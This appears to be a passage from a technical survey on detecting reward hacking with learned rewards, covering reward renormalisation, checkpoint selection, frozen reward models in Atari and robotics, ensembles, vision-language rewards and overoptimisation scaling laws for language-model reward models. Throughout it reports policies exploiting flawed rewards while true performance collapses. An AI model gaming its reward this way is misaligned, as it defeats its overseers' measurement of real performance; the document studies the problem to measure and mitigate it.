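Because comparisons leave a reward's zero point and scale open, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to scale, researchers renormalise the learned reward as they go. Christiano and colleagues set its standard deviation to 1 on robotics tasks and 0.05 on Atari. Ibarz and colleagues renormalised every 100,000 steps, using the mean m and standard deviation s of the raw reward over all the clips labelled so far:

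normalised reward = 0.05 × (raw reward − m) / s

The set of labelled clips grows during training, and later clips usually show better play, so m tends to rise. When m and s are both 1, a behaviour with a raw reward of 2 per step earns 0.05 per step, or 50 over 1,000 steps. If better clips later raise m to 2, the same behaviour earns 0, so the learned return drops by 50 even though the agent acts the same way. The reward network also changes, because Ibarz and colleagues trained it on 6,250 more batches of labels after every 100,000 steps.

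According to imitation's *Reward Networks*, the library's normaliser updates its statistics at every call unless the user switches this off, so evaluating a policy can change the reward scale. The library can also load a saved reward network with or without its normalisation, and the two versions will give the same episode different returns.

This problem is worse in adversarial imitation, because the discriminator keeps learning. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) warn that comparing such returns across timesteps or training runs might be misleading. In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024), the agent's raw reward could fall as training progressed. The paper proposes dividing the agent's reward by the expert's reward from the same discriminator. If the agent's reward falls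 from 40 to 30 while the expert's falls from 50 to 33, the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.91. This correction works only if the reward has a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to both rewards changes the ratio.

A more general remedy is to store trajectories from every checkpoint and score them all with one fixed reward model. Wrappers in the imitation library save the necessary transitions. For example, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) uses one learned distribution of possible rewards to score checkpoints from the Atari game Seaquest, taken after 25, 325, 800 and 1,450 training updates, and reports the predictions alongside the true game scores. The distribution's 5th percentile also gives a pessimistic estimate for each policy. A policy that did nothing had a high average predicted return but a low 5th percentile, so looking only at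 the average would have missed this warning.

Rescoring can reverse the direction of a curve. Suppose an early reward model gives checkpoint A 40 and checkpoint B 70, and a retrained model gives them 20 and 25. A log kept during training records A's score from the early model and B's from the retrained one, so it shows a fall from 40 to 25. Rescoring both checkpoints with either model shows a rise.

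Rescoring with the final reward model is convenient but can hide temporary exploitation. If the reward model was trained alongside the policy, labellers may have seen an exploit and rated it poorly. The final model then gives the exploit a low score, and the learned curve no longer rises where it occurred. A researcher can check for this by using the reward model from a suspicious stretch of training to score the policy checkpoints from before and after that stretch. A frozen reward model avoids the problem if its normalisation is also frozen.

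### Discounted training and undiscounted plots

Agents usually train on discounted rewards, but plots usually show undiscounted sums. Christiano and colleagues used a discount factor γ of 0.995 for robotics and 0.99 for Atari, but did not discount rewards when summing them over a clip. Rocamonde and colleagues define a return as a discounted sum. With γ at 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for about 5% of its undiscounted value.

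The mismatch can make the true curve fall even when no learned reward is involved. Suppose policy A earns 1 per step for 300 steps and then falls over, while policy B earns 0.9 per step for 1,000 steps. The plain returns are 300 for A and 900 for B, but the discounted returns from the starting state are about 95 and 90, so training may favour A. An agent trained directly on the true reward could therefore move from B to A, and its plotted true return would drop from 900 to 300. Plotting the discounted versions of both returns as well would reveal this.

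### A worked example

Suppose one frozen reward model scores five checkpoints from a single run. The table gives invented returns, along with the true return predicted by the line true = 10 × learned, fitted to the first three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Learned return | True return | Predicted true return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 3 | 70 | 700 | 700 | 0 |
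| 4 | 90 | 500 | 900 | 400 |
| 5 | 110 | 200 | 1,100 | 900 |

Subtracting one return from the other would be misleading here, because the returns differ by 630 at checkpoint 3, where nothing is wrong, and by only 90 at checkpoint 5. Once the fitted line converts the learned return into the units of the true return, the gap grows from 0 to 400 and then 900.

The line assumes that the early relationship continues. If the task's true return could not exceed 700, a perfect policy would stay at 700 while the line predicted 900 and then 1,100, and the plot would show gaps of 200 and 400 even though nothing was wrong. Interpreting the gap therefore requires knowing the metric's maximum. In this example, the fall from 700 to 200 is stronger evidence than the gap of 900 because it doesn't depend on extrapolating the line.

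Spearman correlation avoids the scale problem by comparing only rank orders. With n checkpoints, no ties, and d as the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The learned returns have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the true returns have ranks 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Over the first three checkpoints, ρ is 1, and over the last three it is −1. A weak reward with random scatter could also give 0.3, so it helps to compute the correlation separately for early and late training. With only three checkpoints, though, random orderings agree perfectly one time in six.

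A correlation can also use individual episodes instead of checkpoint averages. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.78 between learned and true returns over 150 trajectories. Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, regardless of how steeply the line rises. But these trajectories came from expert data, so the result is weak evidence about a policy that has found an exploit no expert would use. Ibarz and colleagues summed the learned and true rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps and plotted the sums against each other. A reward model that gives its rewards slightly early or late can look poor on the 25-step plot and good on the 1,000-step plot, because timing errors matter less over longer stretches.

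### Which checkpoint gets reported

A results table usually reports one number per run. In the example, the last checkpoint also has the highest learned return, and its true return is 200. The checkpoint with the highest true return reaches 700, and a reader who saw only that number would conclude that the learned reward worked well.

Choosing a checkpoint by the hidden metric leaks that metric into the method, because the metric is then used to decide when training should have stopped. Someone with only a learned reward couldn't make that choice. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains language-model agents, selects each method's checkpoint by its success rate on validation tasks. A method that deteriorates later can still be represented by an earlier checkpoint, so the paper analyses the complete training curves separately.

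Hussenot and colleagues measured how much this kind of leak matters in imitation learning. They trained more than 10,000 agents with three algorithms on nine control tasks, evaluating each agent 20 times, mostly over 50 episodes. They then simulated practitioners who tried 25 hyperparameter settings (choices such as the learning rate) and kept the policy that scored best on a chosen measure. When that measure was the true return, the algorithms matched or beat the expert on almost every task. The researchers regard beating the expert as an artefact of the selection, since an imitator should not outperform the expert it copies. On four tasks with a simulated hand, all three algorithms did much worse when policies were selected by other measures.

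Selecting by the learned return generally worked poorly. The best substitute was the distance between the states the agent visited and those in the demonstrations, which led to true returns close to the expert's. This requires demonstrations, so it wouldn't help with a reward learned only from comparisons or taken from CLIP.

The true reward can leak into the comparison during tuning, before anyone picks a checkpoint. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) tuned each algorithm on the highest environment reward among 10 evaluations. *SynIL* (2026) tuned a setting of the reward-learning method by hand to maximise the learned reward's correlation with the true reward, so a high correlation is no longer independent evidence that the learned reward is good. Ibarz and colleagues tested frozen reward models, each taken from the most successful run. That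 choice should favour the reward model, so a failure is more convincing than it would be with a model from an average run.

Taking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the result, as in Eureka's search. If the true return stays at 500 and each of 20 evaluations has a standard error of 20, the highest score will average about 537. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends fixing the choice of checkpoint before evaluating it on independent data. This removes the bias from noise, but the leak remains if the hidden metric was used to choose the checkpoint.

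The size of the effect varies. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) rescored the same language-model runs under several rules and found that reporting the best checkpoint, instead of the one at a fixed training budget, added 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. In the ship-navigation experiments of *JaxNaviSim* (2026), selecting on the test data instead of a separate month of data raised the main metric by only 0.13 percentage points on average. These figures can't be extrapolated to runs with severe reward hacking, where the best and last checkpoints can be hundreds of points apart.

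Always reporting the last checkpoint also has a drawback, because ordinary training is unstable and an earlier policy may be better. Echevarrieta and colleagues trained agents on the true reward in seven control tasks, with 30 runs each. They compared the last policy with one chosen through periodic tests of five episodes, which required about 20% more interaction with the environment. The chosen policy was better in about 66% of comparisons. These tests leaked no information because the agents were already training on the true reward.

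With a learned reward, the equivalent is to select checkpoints by their learned return on fresh episodes. *PragReST* (2026) does this for a language model, grading every checkpoint with the training reward on held-out examples so that the test benchmarks can't influence the choice. If the policy has hacked the reward, this rule may well select the hacked policy. Selecting without the true reward can also be unreliable for other reasons. In *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022), policies from adversarial methods varied widely in true return when the researchers selected them by signals available during training.

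Researchers who have the full curves can report the true return at all three checkpoints and note that picking the checkpoint with the highest true return required the hidden metric. In the example, choosing by the learned return alone gives a true return of 200 instead of 700.

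## What have the curves shown in experiments with learned rewards?

In several well-known experiments, policies trained on learned rewards reached high true returns as long as a labeller kept judging their latest behaviour. Some of the clearest failures appeared when researchers stopped the labelling, froze the reward model and trained a new policy on it.

### Labels from the whole of training or only the start

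Christiano and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated robotics tasks, including Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah. For each task, one policy learned from 700 human comparisons, and others learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons by a synthetic labeller. With 700 comparisons, policies trained on the learned reward achieved true returns nearly as high as those trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward is also high for behaviour that usually comes just before a reward.

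Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, where human labels led to much higher true returns than synthetic ones because the contractors were instructed to put standing upright ahead of speed. People can't see torques in a video, so the researchers had removed the penalty for large torques from the true rewards. These returns are therefore not directly comparable with standard Gymnasium returns.

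Results in seven Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, agents in BeamRider and Pong matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward, while agents in Breakout and Space Invaders improved a lot but never reached that level. With human labels, the Q*bert agent did not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

These plots show only the true return. They are good evidence that the method worked, but they can't show whether the learned return kept rising after the true return levelled off.

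In the same paper, Christiano and colleagues tested a variant in which every comparison came from the beginning of training. The resulting policies did poorly, and some behaved bizarrely. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. They explain that the policy's behaviour changes during training, so a reward network fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones.

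The Pong failure would be easy to miss on a plot because the true return would never fall. An untrained agent scores close to −21, the worst possible score, and an agent that neither wins nor loses a point scores 0, so the true return would rise a long way and then level off.

### Frozen reward models in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues tested frozen reward models in nine Atari games. In each game, they first trained a policy and a reward model jointly, starting from human demonstrations and using 6,800 synthetic comparisons. They then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The frozen model did not lead to significantly higher scores than joint training in any game, even though the new agent never had to follow the inaccurate early versions of the reward. Scores were much lower in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

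Yet joint training had produced competent players in these three games. In Hero, the jointly trained agents averaged about 35,000 points, compared with about 106,000 for the same kind of agent trained on the true reward. The corresponding averages were about 3,000 and 4,640 in Montezuma's Revenge, and about 52,000 and 42,500 in Private Eye, where the learned reward had led to a better score than the true one. Anyone who judged the reward models by the policies trained alongside them would have considered at least two of them good.

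Ibarz and colleagues added these three games to the usual Atari set because they are hard to explore. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so many pairs of clips are tied at zero, and the labels contain less information about what is worth doing.

The published training curves for the three games show the learned return rising sharply while the game score collapses. The score fell when the agent learned to exploit the reward model. Because the reward was frozen, renormalisation can't explain the rise in learned return. But each plot shows a single seed, so the timing of the collapse may vary a lot between runs.

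Ibarz and colleagues trace the weakness partly to timing. Each comparison is between 25-step clips and depends only on the total reward in each, so moving a reward a few steps earlier or later rarely changes the answer. The labels therefore provide little information about exactly when a reward is due, and an agent can exploit this in some games. Suppose a reward model gives a point when the character gets close to a key, rather than when it picks the key up. In clips of competent play, the two events nearly always occur together, so the model looks accurate. But a new agent could collect points forever by repeatedly approaching the key and walking away without picking it up.

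### How new labels close loopholes

Under joint training, an agent that finds a loophole produces clips of it. The labeller marks those clips down, and the next update lowers the reward for that behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples chosen to fool it.

In these experiments, the synthetic labeller labelled clips immediately after each round of 100,000 steps, but human contractors did so about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. An exploit could therefore run for roughly 1.2 million steps before a person saw it and could begin to correct it.

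The team also requested fewer labels as training went on. Their schedule works out to about 50 pairs of clips per round at the start and about 5 at the end. If a late exploit takes up 1% of the agent's time, it will appear in the ten clips sampled per round only about once in ten rounds, so a loophole the agent rarely uses won't close quickly.

This may help explain the temporary failures that Ibarz and colleagues saw during joint training. In some runs, especially those with noisy labels, the true score dropped for a while as the learned reward rose, then recovered. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. A researcher who evaluated only the final policy, or saved checkpoints too far apart, could miss the temporary drops.

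New labels also help only if the labeller objects to the behaviour. In the runs with human labels, the labellers for Pong and Breakout prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent could then sometimes benefit from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller punished deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. More comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced these habits. These results each come from one run per labelling schedule or a few runs at most, so they are best read as examples.

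Even synthetic labels did not always help. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air, and the agent never learned to do so. Staying underwater ended the game, but the extra time for shooting enemies outweighed the small penalty the researchers had set for ending a game. The labeller's reward therefore favoured staying underwater, so the labels could not discourage it. Joint training averaged about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for training on the true reward.

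### Relearning in HalfCheetah

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) focuses on frozen rewards, which Ibarz and colleagues covered in about half a page, and investigates what makes relearning fail. Its experiments used a version of HalfCheetah that includes the robot's horizontal position in its observations. This gave the reward network all the information that the true reward depends on, so missing information could not explain a failure.

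McKinney and colleagues trained each reward model on 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds. They varied the original policy's total training budget from 1 million to 8 million steps. The policy trained for 20,000 steps between rounds of labelling with the smallest budget and 160,000 with the largest. For each budget, they ran reward learning ten times, then froze each of the ten learned rewards and trained five new policies on it, for a total of 50 relearning runs per budget.

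Larger budgets led to higher true returns for the original policies but lower true returns for the relearned ones. Ranking the reward models by the true returns of the policies trained alongside them would therefore have given roughly the wrong order.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause is the data. In an example from the 1-million-step budget, the labelled clips covered the whole range from poor to good running. In an example from the 8-million-step budget, the clips were concentrated at high true rewards, because the policy became good early in labelling and stayed good. The reward model therefore had many examples for distinguishing fast running from slightly faster running, but few for distinguishing a failed first step from a promising one. A new policy needs the reward model to make the latter distinction because it starts with random movements.

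This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because changing the budget changes both the clips and how far the policy optimises each version of the reward between labels. A more direct test would keep the large budget and add labelled clips of poor running. The effect did not appear in a small gridworld, where an agent crosses a 10 × 10 room to reach a corner. Relearned policies did slightly better there than the originals, and larger budgets did not noticeably harm them, even though the learned reward moved further from the true one as measured by EPIC, a distance between reward functions.

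The HalfCheetah plots also show true returns without the matching learned returns. A relearned policy with a low true return may have exploited the reward, or the reward may have guided it so poorly at the start that it never earned much learned reward either. McKinney and colleagues' explanation, that the reward gives poor supervision to an untrained policy, is compatible with the second possibility, so relearning failure doesn't necessarily indicate reward hacking.

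On other tasks, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) makes the missing comparison by scoring policies trained on a learned reward and policies trained on the true reward under both rewards. The policies trained on the learned reward did badly at the real task, yet they consistently scored higher on the learned reward than the policies trained on the true reward, which did well at the task. Poor optimisation can't explain this, since the policies did earn high learned reward. The reward models also predicted preferences about as accurately on held-out data as on their training data, so a standard check for overfitting would not have revealed the problem.

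### What ensembles can and cannot fix

A reward model's errors are often largest where it has no data. McKinney and colleagues studied this in a second gridworld, a 20 × 20 grid split into an inside half and an outside half by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns true reward for staying inside. The original policies soon stayed there, so the comparisons contained little data about the outside half.

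When a single network provided the reward, some relearned policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearned policy did at least as well as its original. The ensemble made hardly any difference to the original policies, so its benefit appeared only with relearning.

In this gridworld, the researchers calculated the relearned policy directly from the reward instead of training it by trial and error. A bad result must therefore come from the reward, which makes this experiment easier to interpret than the HalfCheetah one. The single networks gave some outside cells a higher reward than any inside cell, and the calculated policy went to those outside cells.

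A rough calculation shows why averaging helps so much. Suppose the best inside reward is 10, and a network's rewards for 200 unfamiliar outside cells are independent random errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. Each cell then has a 0.6% chance of exceeding 10, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 71%. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 4/√5, or about 1.8, and the chance that any cell exceeds 10 falls to about 2 in a million. An optimal policy exploits the largest error, so a moderate reduction in the typical error can almost eliminate the exploit.

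Real ensembles benefit less, because their members learn from overlapping data and may make the same mistakes. Christiano and colleagues averaged three networks in most of their experiments. Ibarz and colleagues used a single network, so it's unclear whether an ensemble would have prevented the collapses in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. If badly timed rewards caused them, every network trained on the same 25-step clips could have had the same weakness.

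### Relearning that mostly worked

Relearned policies sometimes perform as well as jointly trained ones, or better. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) froze learned rewards for two DeepMind Control tasks and used them to train new policies from scratch. In the two-legged walker task, these relearned policies usually did slightly worse than the policies trained alongside the reward, which the paper interprets as a sign of overfitting. In the four-legged robot task, they did worse, equally well or better depending on the amount of feedback. The paper's own method, which also trains the reward network to predict how the robot moves, led to better relearned policies than the standard method.

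Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started from a flawed hand-written reward and learned a correction g:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its episodes with those of a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. A synthetic labeller picks the better episode in each pair. The loss function discourages correcting the hand-written reward where it already ranked the pair correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, the loss favours lowering the worse episode's reward over raising the better one's. The correction therefore acts mainly on bad behaviour that had received too much reward.

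The researchers then trained new policies on the repaired rewards, with three seeds per task. The tasks were:

- traffic control, where the original reward had led automated cars to block an on-ramp
- pandemic policy, where the original reward ignored the political cost of lockdowns
- insulin dosing for a simulated patient with diabetes, where the original reward put the cost of treatment ahead of health

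In all three environments, the new policies were nearly optimal under the true reward when they trained for as many steps as the policies used during the repair. With longer training, the traffic policies maintained their performance, the pandemic policies improved, and the insulin policies eventually deteriorated.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible for someone repeating the same procedure, but the number of steps is only a rough guide to how far a policy has moved from the behaviour that the labeller saw. A more efficient algorithm could reach unfamiliar behaviour in fewer steps. The plots for this test also show only the true return, so unstable training could have contributed to the insulin result.

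The paper's experiments also show that joint training and an ensemble are not always enough. One baseline learned a reward from scratch with five networks, using new comparisons in every round. Its true return repeatedly fell after new labels arrived and then recovered. In one gridworld, a robot earns true reward the first time it visits each tomato plant. After 1,800 comparisons, the baseline had been trained on many pairs in which the robot that visited more tomato squares was preferred. It learned to reward repeat visits too, and the resulting policy stayed at a single tomato. All five networks had learned from the same comparisons, so they probably made the same mistake, which averaging their outputs would not remove.

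### Frozen vision-language rewards

Baumli and colleagues trained agents in a simulated house and on an emulated phone, using rewards from CLIP, a pretrained vision-language model. They found that the learned and true returns rose together, even though CLIP stayed frozen throughout training.

Their reward depends on how well the image o matches the goal l compared with other goals:

p = exp(s(o, l)/τ) / Σ exp(s(o, l′)/τ)

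Here s is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the text, τ is a constant that controls how sharply the scores separate, and the sum runs over a fixed set of possible goals, including l. If p exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. An image that loosely resembles every goal therefore scores poorly, and the agent can't accumulate reward by staying in a state that CLIP wrongly scores above the threshold.

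Larger CLIP models classified recorded images more accurately and also led to higher true returns. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget, where reward hacking means that the true reward falls while CLIP's reward keeps rising. The agents might have found errors in CLIP's reward with more training, but the result shows that a frozen reward can remain useful for a whole training run.

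A more recent experiment had the opposite outcome. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen vision-language model to check whether a robot arm had completed Meta-World's Assemble-Nut task. The paper plots the model's reward and the true success over five seeds. The reward increased during training, but the policies never completed the task. The model often registered success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut.

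Both experiments used a reward of 0 or 1, so capping the reward doesn't by itself prevent exploitation. Where the errors occur probably matters more. In Assemble-Nut, the arm has to pick up the nut before it can put it in place, and the learned reward mistakes picking it up for success. A policy that earns the full reward at that point gains no more by continuing. An error that is harder to reach than the goal would do much less damage.

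Gumbsch and colleagues addressed this by improving the model's prompt before training, using a few expert demonstrations. They cut every demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and stop at different times, most of them before the task is complete. A second vision-language model then proposed new prompts, and the search kept those that scored higher on

score = true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

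The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the model correctly classifies as unfinished. The weights reflect how errors affect a policy. A missed success slows learning, but the policy can learn to pursue false successes instead of the intended goal.

Such lopsided weights can favour a useless prompt. A prompt that recognises 90% of successes but wrongly accepts 5% of unfinished clips scores 0.959, while one that rejects everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, although it gives the policy nothing to learn from. The researchers found that a search rarely recovered after reaching such a prompt, so they ran several independent searches and kept the best result. Across a range of simulated tasks, the improved prompts led to better policies than other vision-language rewards, with the reward fixed during training. The demonstrations had exposed the early false successes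 in advance, much as new labels expose loopholes during joint training.

### Recent control experiments with both returns

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, plotted true and observed returns for the Gymnasium tasks Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah, over ten seeds each. The observed reward was each task's normal reward with faults added by the researchers, not a learned reward. In HalfCheetah, for example, the robot received a bonus when its front was low and its speed was high, as if a sensor had failed. The true return excluded the bonus.

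Standard agents learned to collect these bonuses at the expense of the real task. The researchers knew exactly where the fault was, so they knew what caused the gap. Each plot also included an agent trained on the true reward, which gives an estimate of the best achievable true return. Experiments with learned rewards could use the same reference curve whenever the true reward is known, as Christiano and colleagues did.

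The evidence for humanoids is more limited, and the experiment by Rocamonde and colleagues had no ground-truth curve. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) reports that a humanoid trained on a hand-written reward had its waist jammed at the 45-degree limit on every step, while its logged reward and fall rate both looked better than the corrected policy's.

### What frozen rewards reveal

During joint training, the reward model only has to be right about behaviour near the current policy. An early version might reward a robot for getting up, and a later one for running faster. If the robot no longer falls, the later version can stop penalising lying down without affecting the policy. A new policy trained only on the final version starts on the ground and may never get up.

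Some training procedures make this forgetting more likely. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward network on only the latest 3,000 labels so that it would adapt to the policy's new behaviour. With 5,500 labels in total, the network was no longer being trained on the first 2,500 by the end. This is reasonable if the aim is to improve the current policy, but the final network describes the task less completely.

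A relearning test therefore both removes the corrections that new labels provide and starts from a policy whose behaviour may be unlike anything in the recent data. Researchers could separate these effects by also continuing to train the original policy on the frozen reward. If its true return falls as its learned return rises, new labels had been preventing exploitation. If its true return stays high while new policies fail, the reward probably lacks guidance for untrained policies, or the new policies have found an exploit that the original did not find. Plotting the learned return of the new policies would help distinguish these explanations.

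McKinney and colleagues point out that if relearning fails, someone who needs a policy only for the original environment can keep the policy and discard the reward. The failure matters much more if the reward is meant for a different network, a stronger algorithm or a new environment. A single relearning run is not enough to approve a reward for reuse, since the single-network rewards in their gridworld produced both excellent policies and policies that earned almost nothing.

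## How does the gap change as optimisation continues?

The Atari and HalfCheetah experiments with frozen rewards show that new policies can fail badly, but they don't give a formula for how far a policy can go before its true return falls. Language models are convenient for finding such a formula because researchers can train many reward models of different sizes and optimise against each of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and fitted curves to the results.

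### Gold reward models

Gao and colleagues needed more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model scored pairs of responses from a language model, and the response with the higher score won the comparison. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each frozen proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The gold model serves the same purpose here as the synthetic labeller did in Atari.

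They compared two ways of optimising. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone, draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means more optimisation, and the KL divergence from the initial policy follows from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural. A single sample gives a KL divergence of 0, 1,000 samples give 5.9, and 60,000 give 10.0.

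Scores on a single prompt change erratically as the number of samples grows, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge". With 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

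### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence, with the initial policy's reward set to 0. These two formulas fitted well:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how much optimisation helps, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. Both have to be fitted separately for each method.

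The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so log d = α/β − 1 at the peak. Substituting these values of d into the formulas gives the peak heights. A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the value of d at the peak. The table also shows an illustrative case with α = 1 and β = 0.3.

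| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Return to zero | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| Example: peak | R = 0.83 at d = 1.7 | R = 3.1 at d = 10.3 |
| Example: return to zero | d = 3.3 | d = 28.0 |

With these coefficients, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling would peak at about 43 samples and return to zero at about 180,000. Under reinforcement learning, it always returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the value of d at which it peaks. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the gold reward peaked after 1,000 steps, the gain would therefore be gone after about 2,700.

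The proxy reward kept rising, roughly in proportion to d, although Gao and colleagues found no formula that predicted it well. If it rises as a·d for some constant a, the gap under reinforcement learning is

gap = d(a − α + β log d)

The first part, a − α, can open a gap without a decline in the gold reward. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. An output that the proxy scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in gold reward. Half of the apparent gain is noise, and the gap widens as selection gets stricter, but the gold reward still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to a different problem, which the β term captures: the policy moves to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn from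 ordinary answers that longer is better and then reward answers that are far too long.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

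Even with a correct formula, the peak can be hard to predict early in training. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the reinforcement-learning peak from d = 10 to d = 55 and raises its height from 3.1 to 10.9. Yet the two curves are equal at d = 1, because log 1 is 0, and differ by only about 9% at d = 2, which noise in the early measurements could easily hide.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant across proxy sizes while β fell smoothly, so the gold reward peaked later and at a higher value.

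More preference data also helped, though less regularly. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same data four times did not improve gold reward, but using four times as much data improved it substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out the role of data more exactly. They proved an upper limit on the average gain in true reward in a simplified model, where each response has an independent reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

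gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

A policy can gain by moving further from the initial policy until it reaches the limit set by the comparison data. Moving further can't raise that limit, so the KL budget, which is the allowed KL divergence from the initial policy, should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If we ignore the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the useful budget and raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

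The square-root-logarithmic form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gain in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It describes the best result that the data can support, so it levels off where Gao's curves fall. This makes it useful for deciding how far to optimise, but much less useful for predicting how much results worsen beyond that point.

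Policy size had surprisingly little effect on the peak or the gap in Gao's experiments. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence with almost the same gap. The comparison covered only two sizes, and later results differ. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies on verdicts from language-model judges. When the judges reasoned before answering, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one near step 320, while smaller ones peaked near the end of training, around step 460. These results don't directly contradict Gao's, because a larger policy may cover more KL divergence per step.

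Raychev and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge doesn't always provide a better reward. On a fixed set of story pairs, one judge agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time and a later version agreed 82.3% of the time, but the earlier version produced the better policy. Accuracy on existing stories doesn't measure which errors a policy will find, so it can't replace a gold curve. The gold curve is also limited here, because the gold model learned from Reddit votes and belongs to the same model family as the judges.

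Gao and colleagues also estimated the effect of collecting new labels during training. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each stage, the formula predicts an extra gold reward of βd log k. In the illustrative case, a policy at d = 28 has lost its whole gain under a single proxy but would reach 11.7 with four stages. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the stage distances sum to d. The prediction is consistent with the Atari results, where persistent reward hacking appeared only when labelling stopped.

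### KL penalties

A common precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from the initial policy π₀:

penalised reward = learned reward − λ log[π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)]

A larger KL penalty weight, λ, keeps the policy closer to behaviour that the reward model has seen. In Gao's experiments, the penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so its effect on gold reward was the same as stopping early. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

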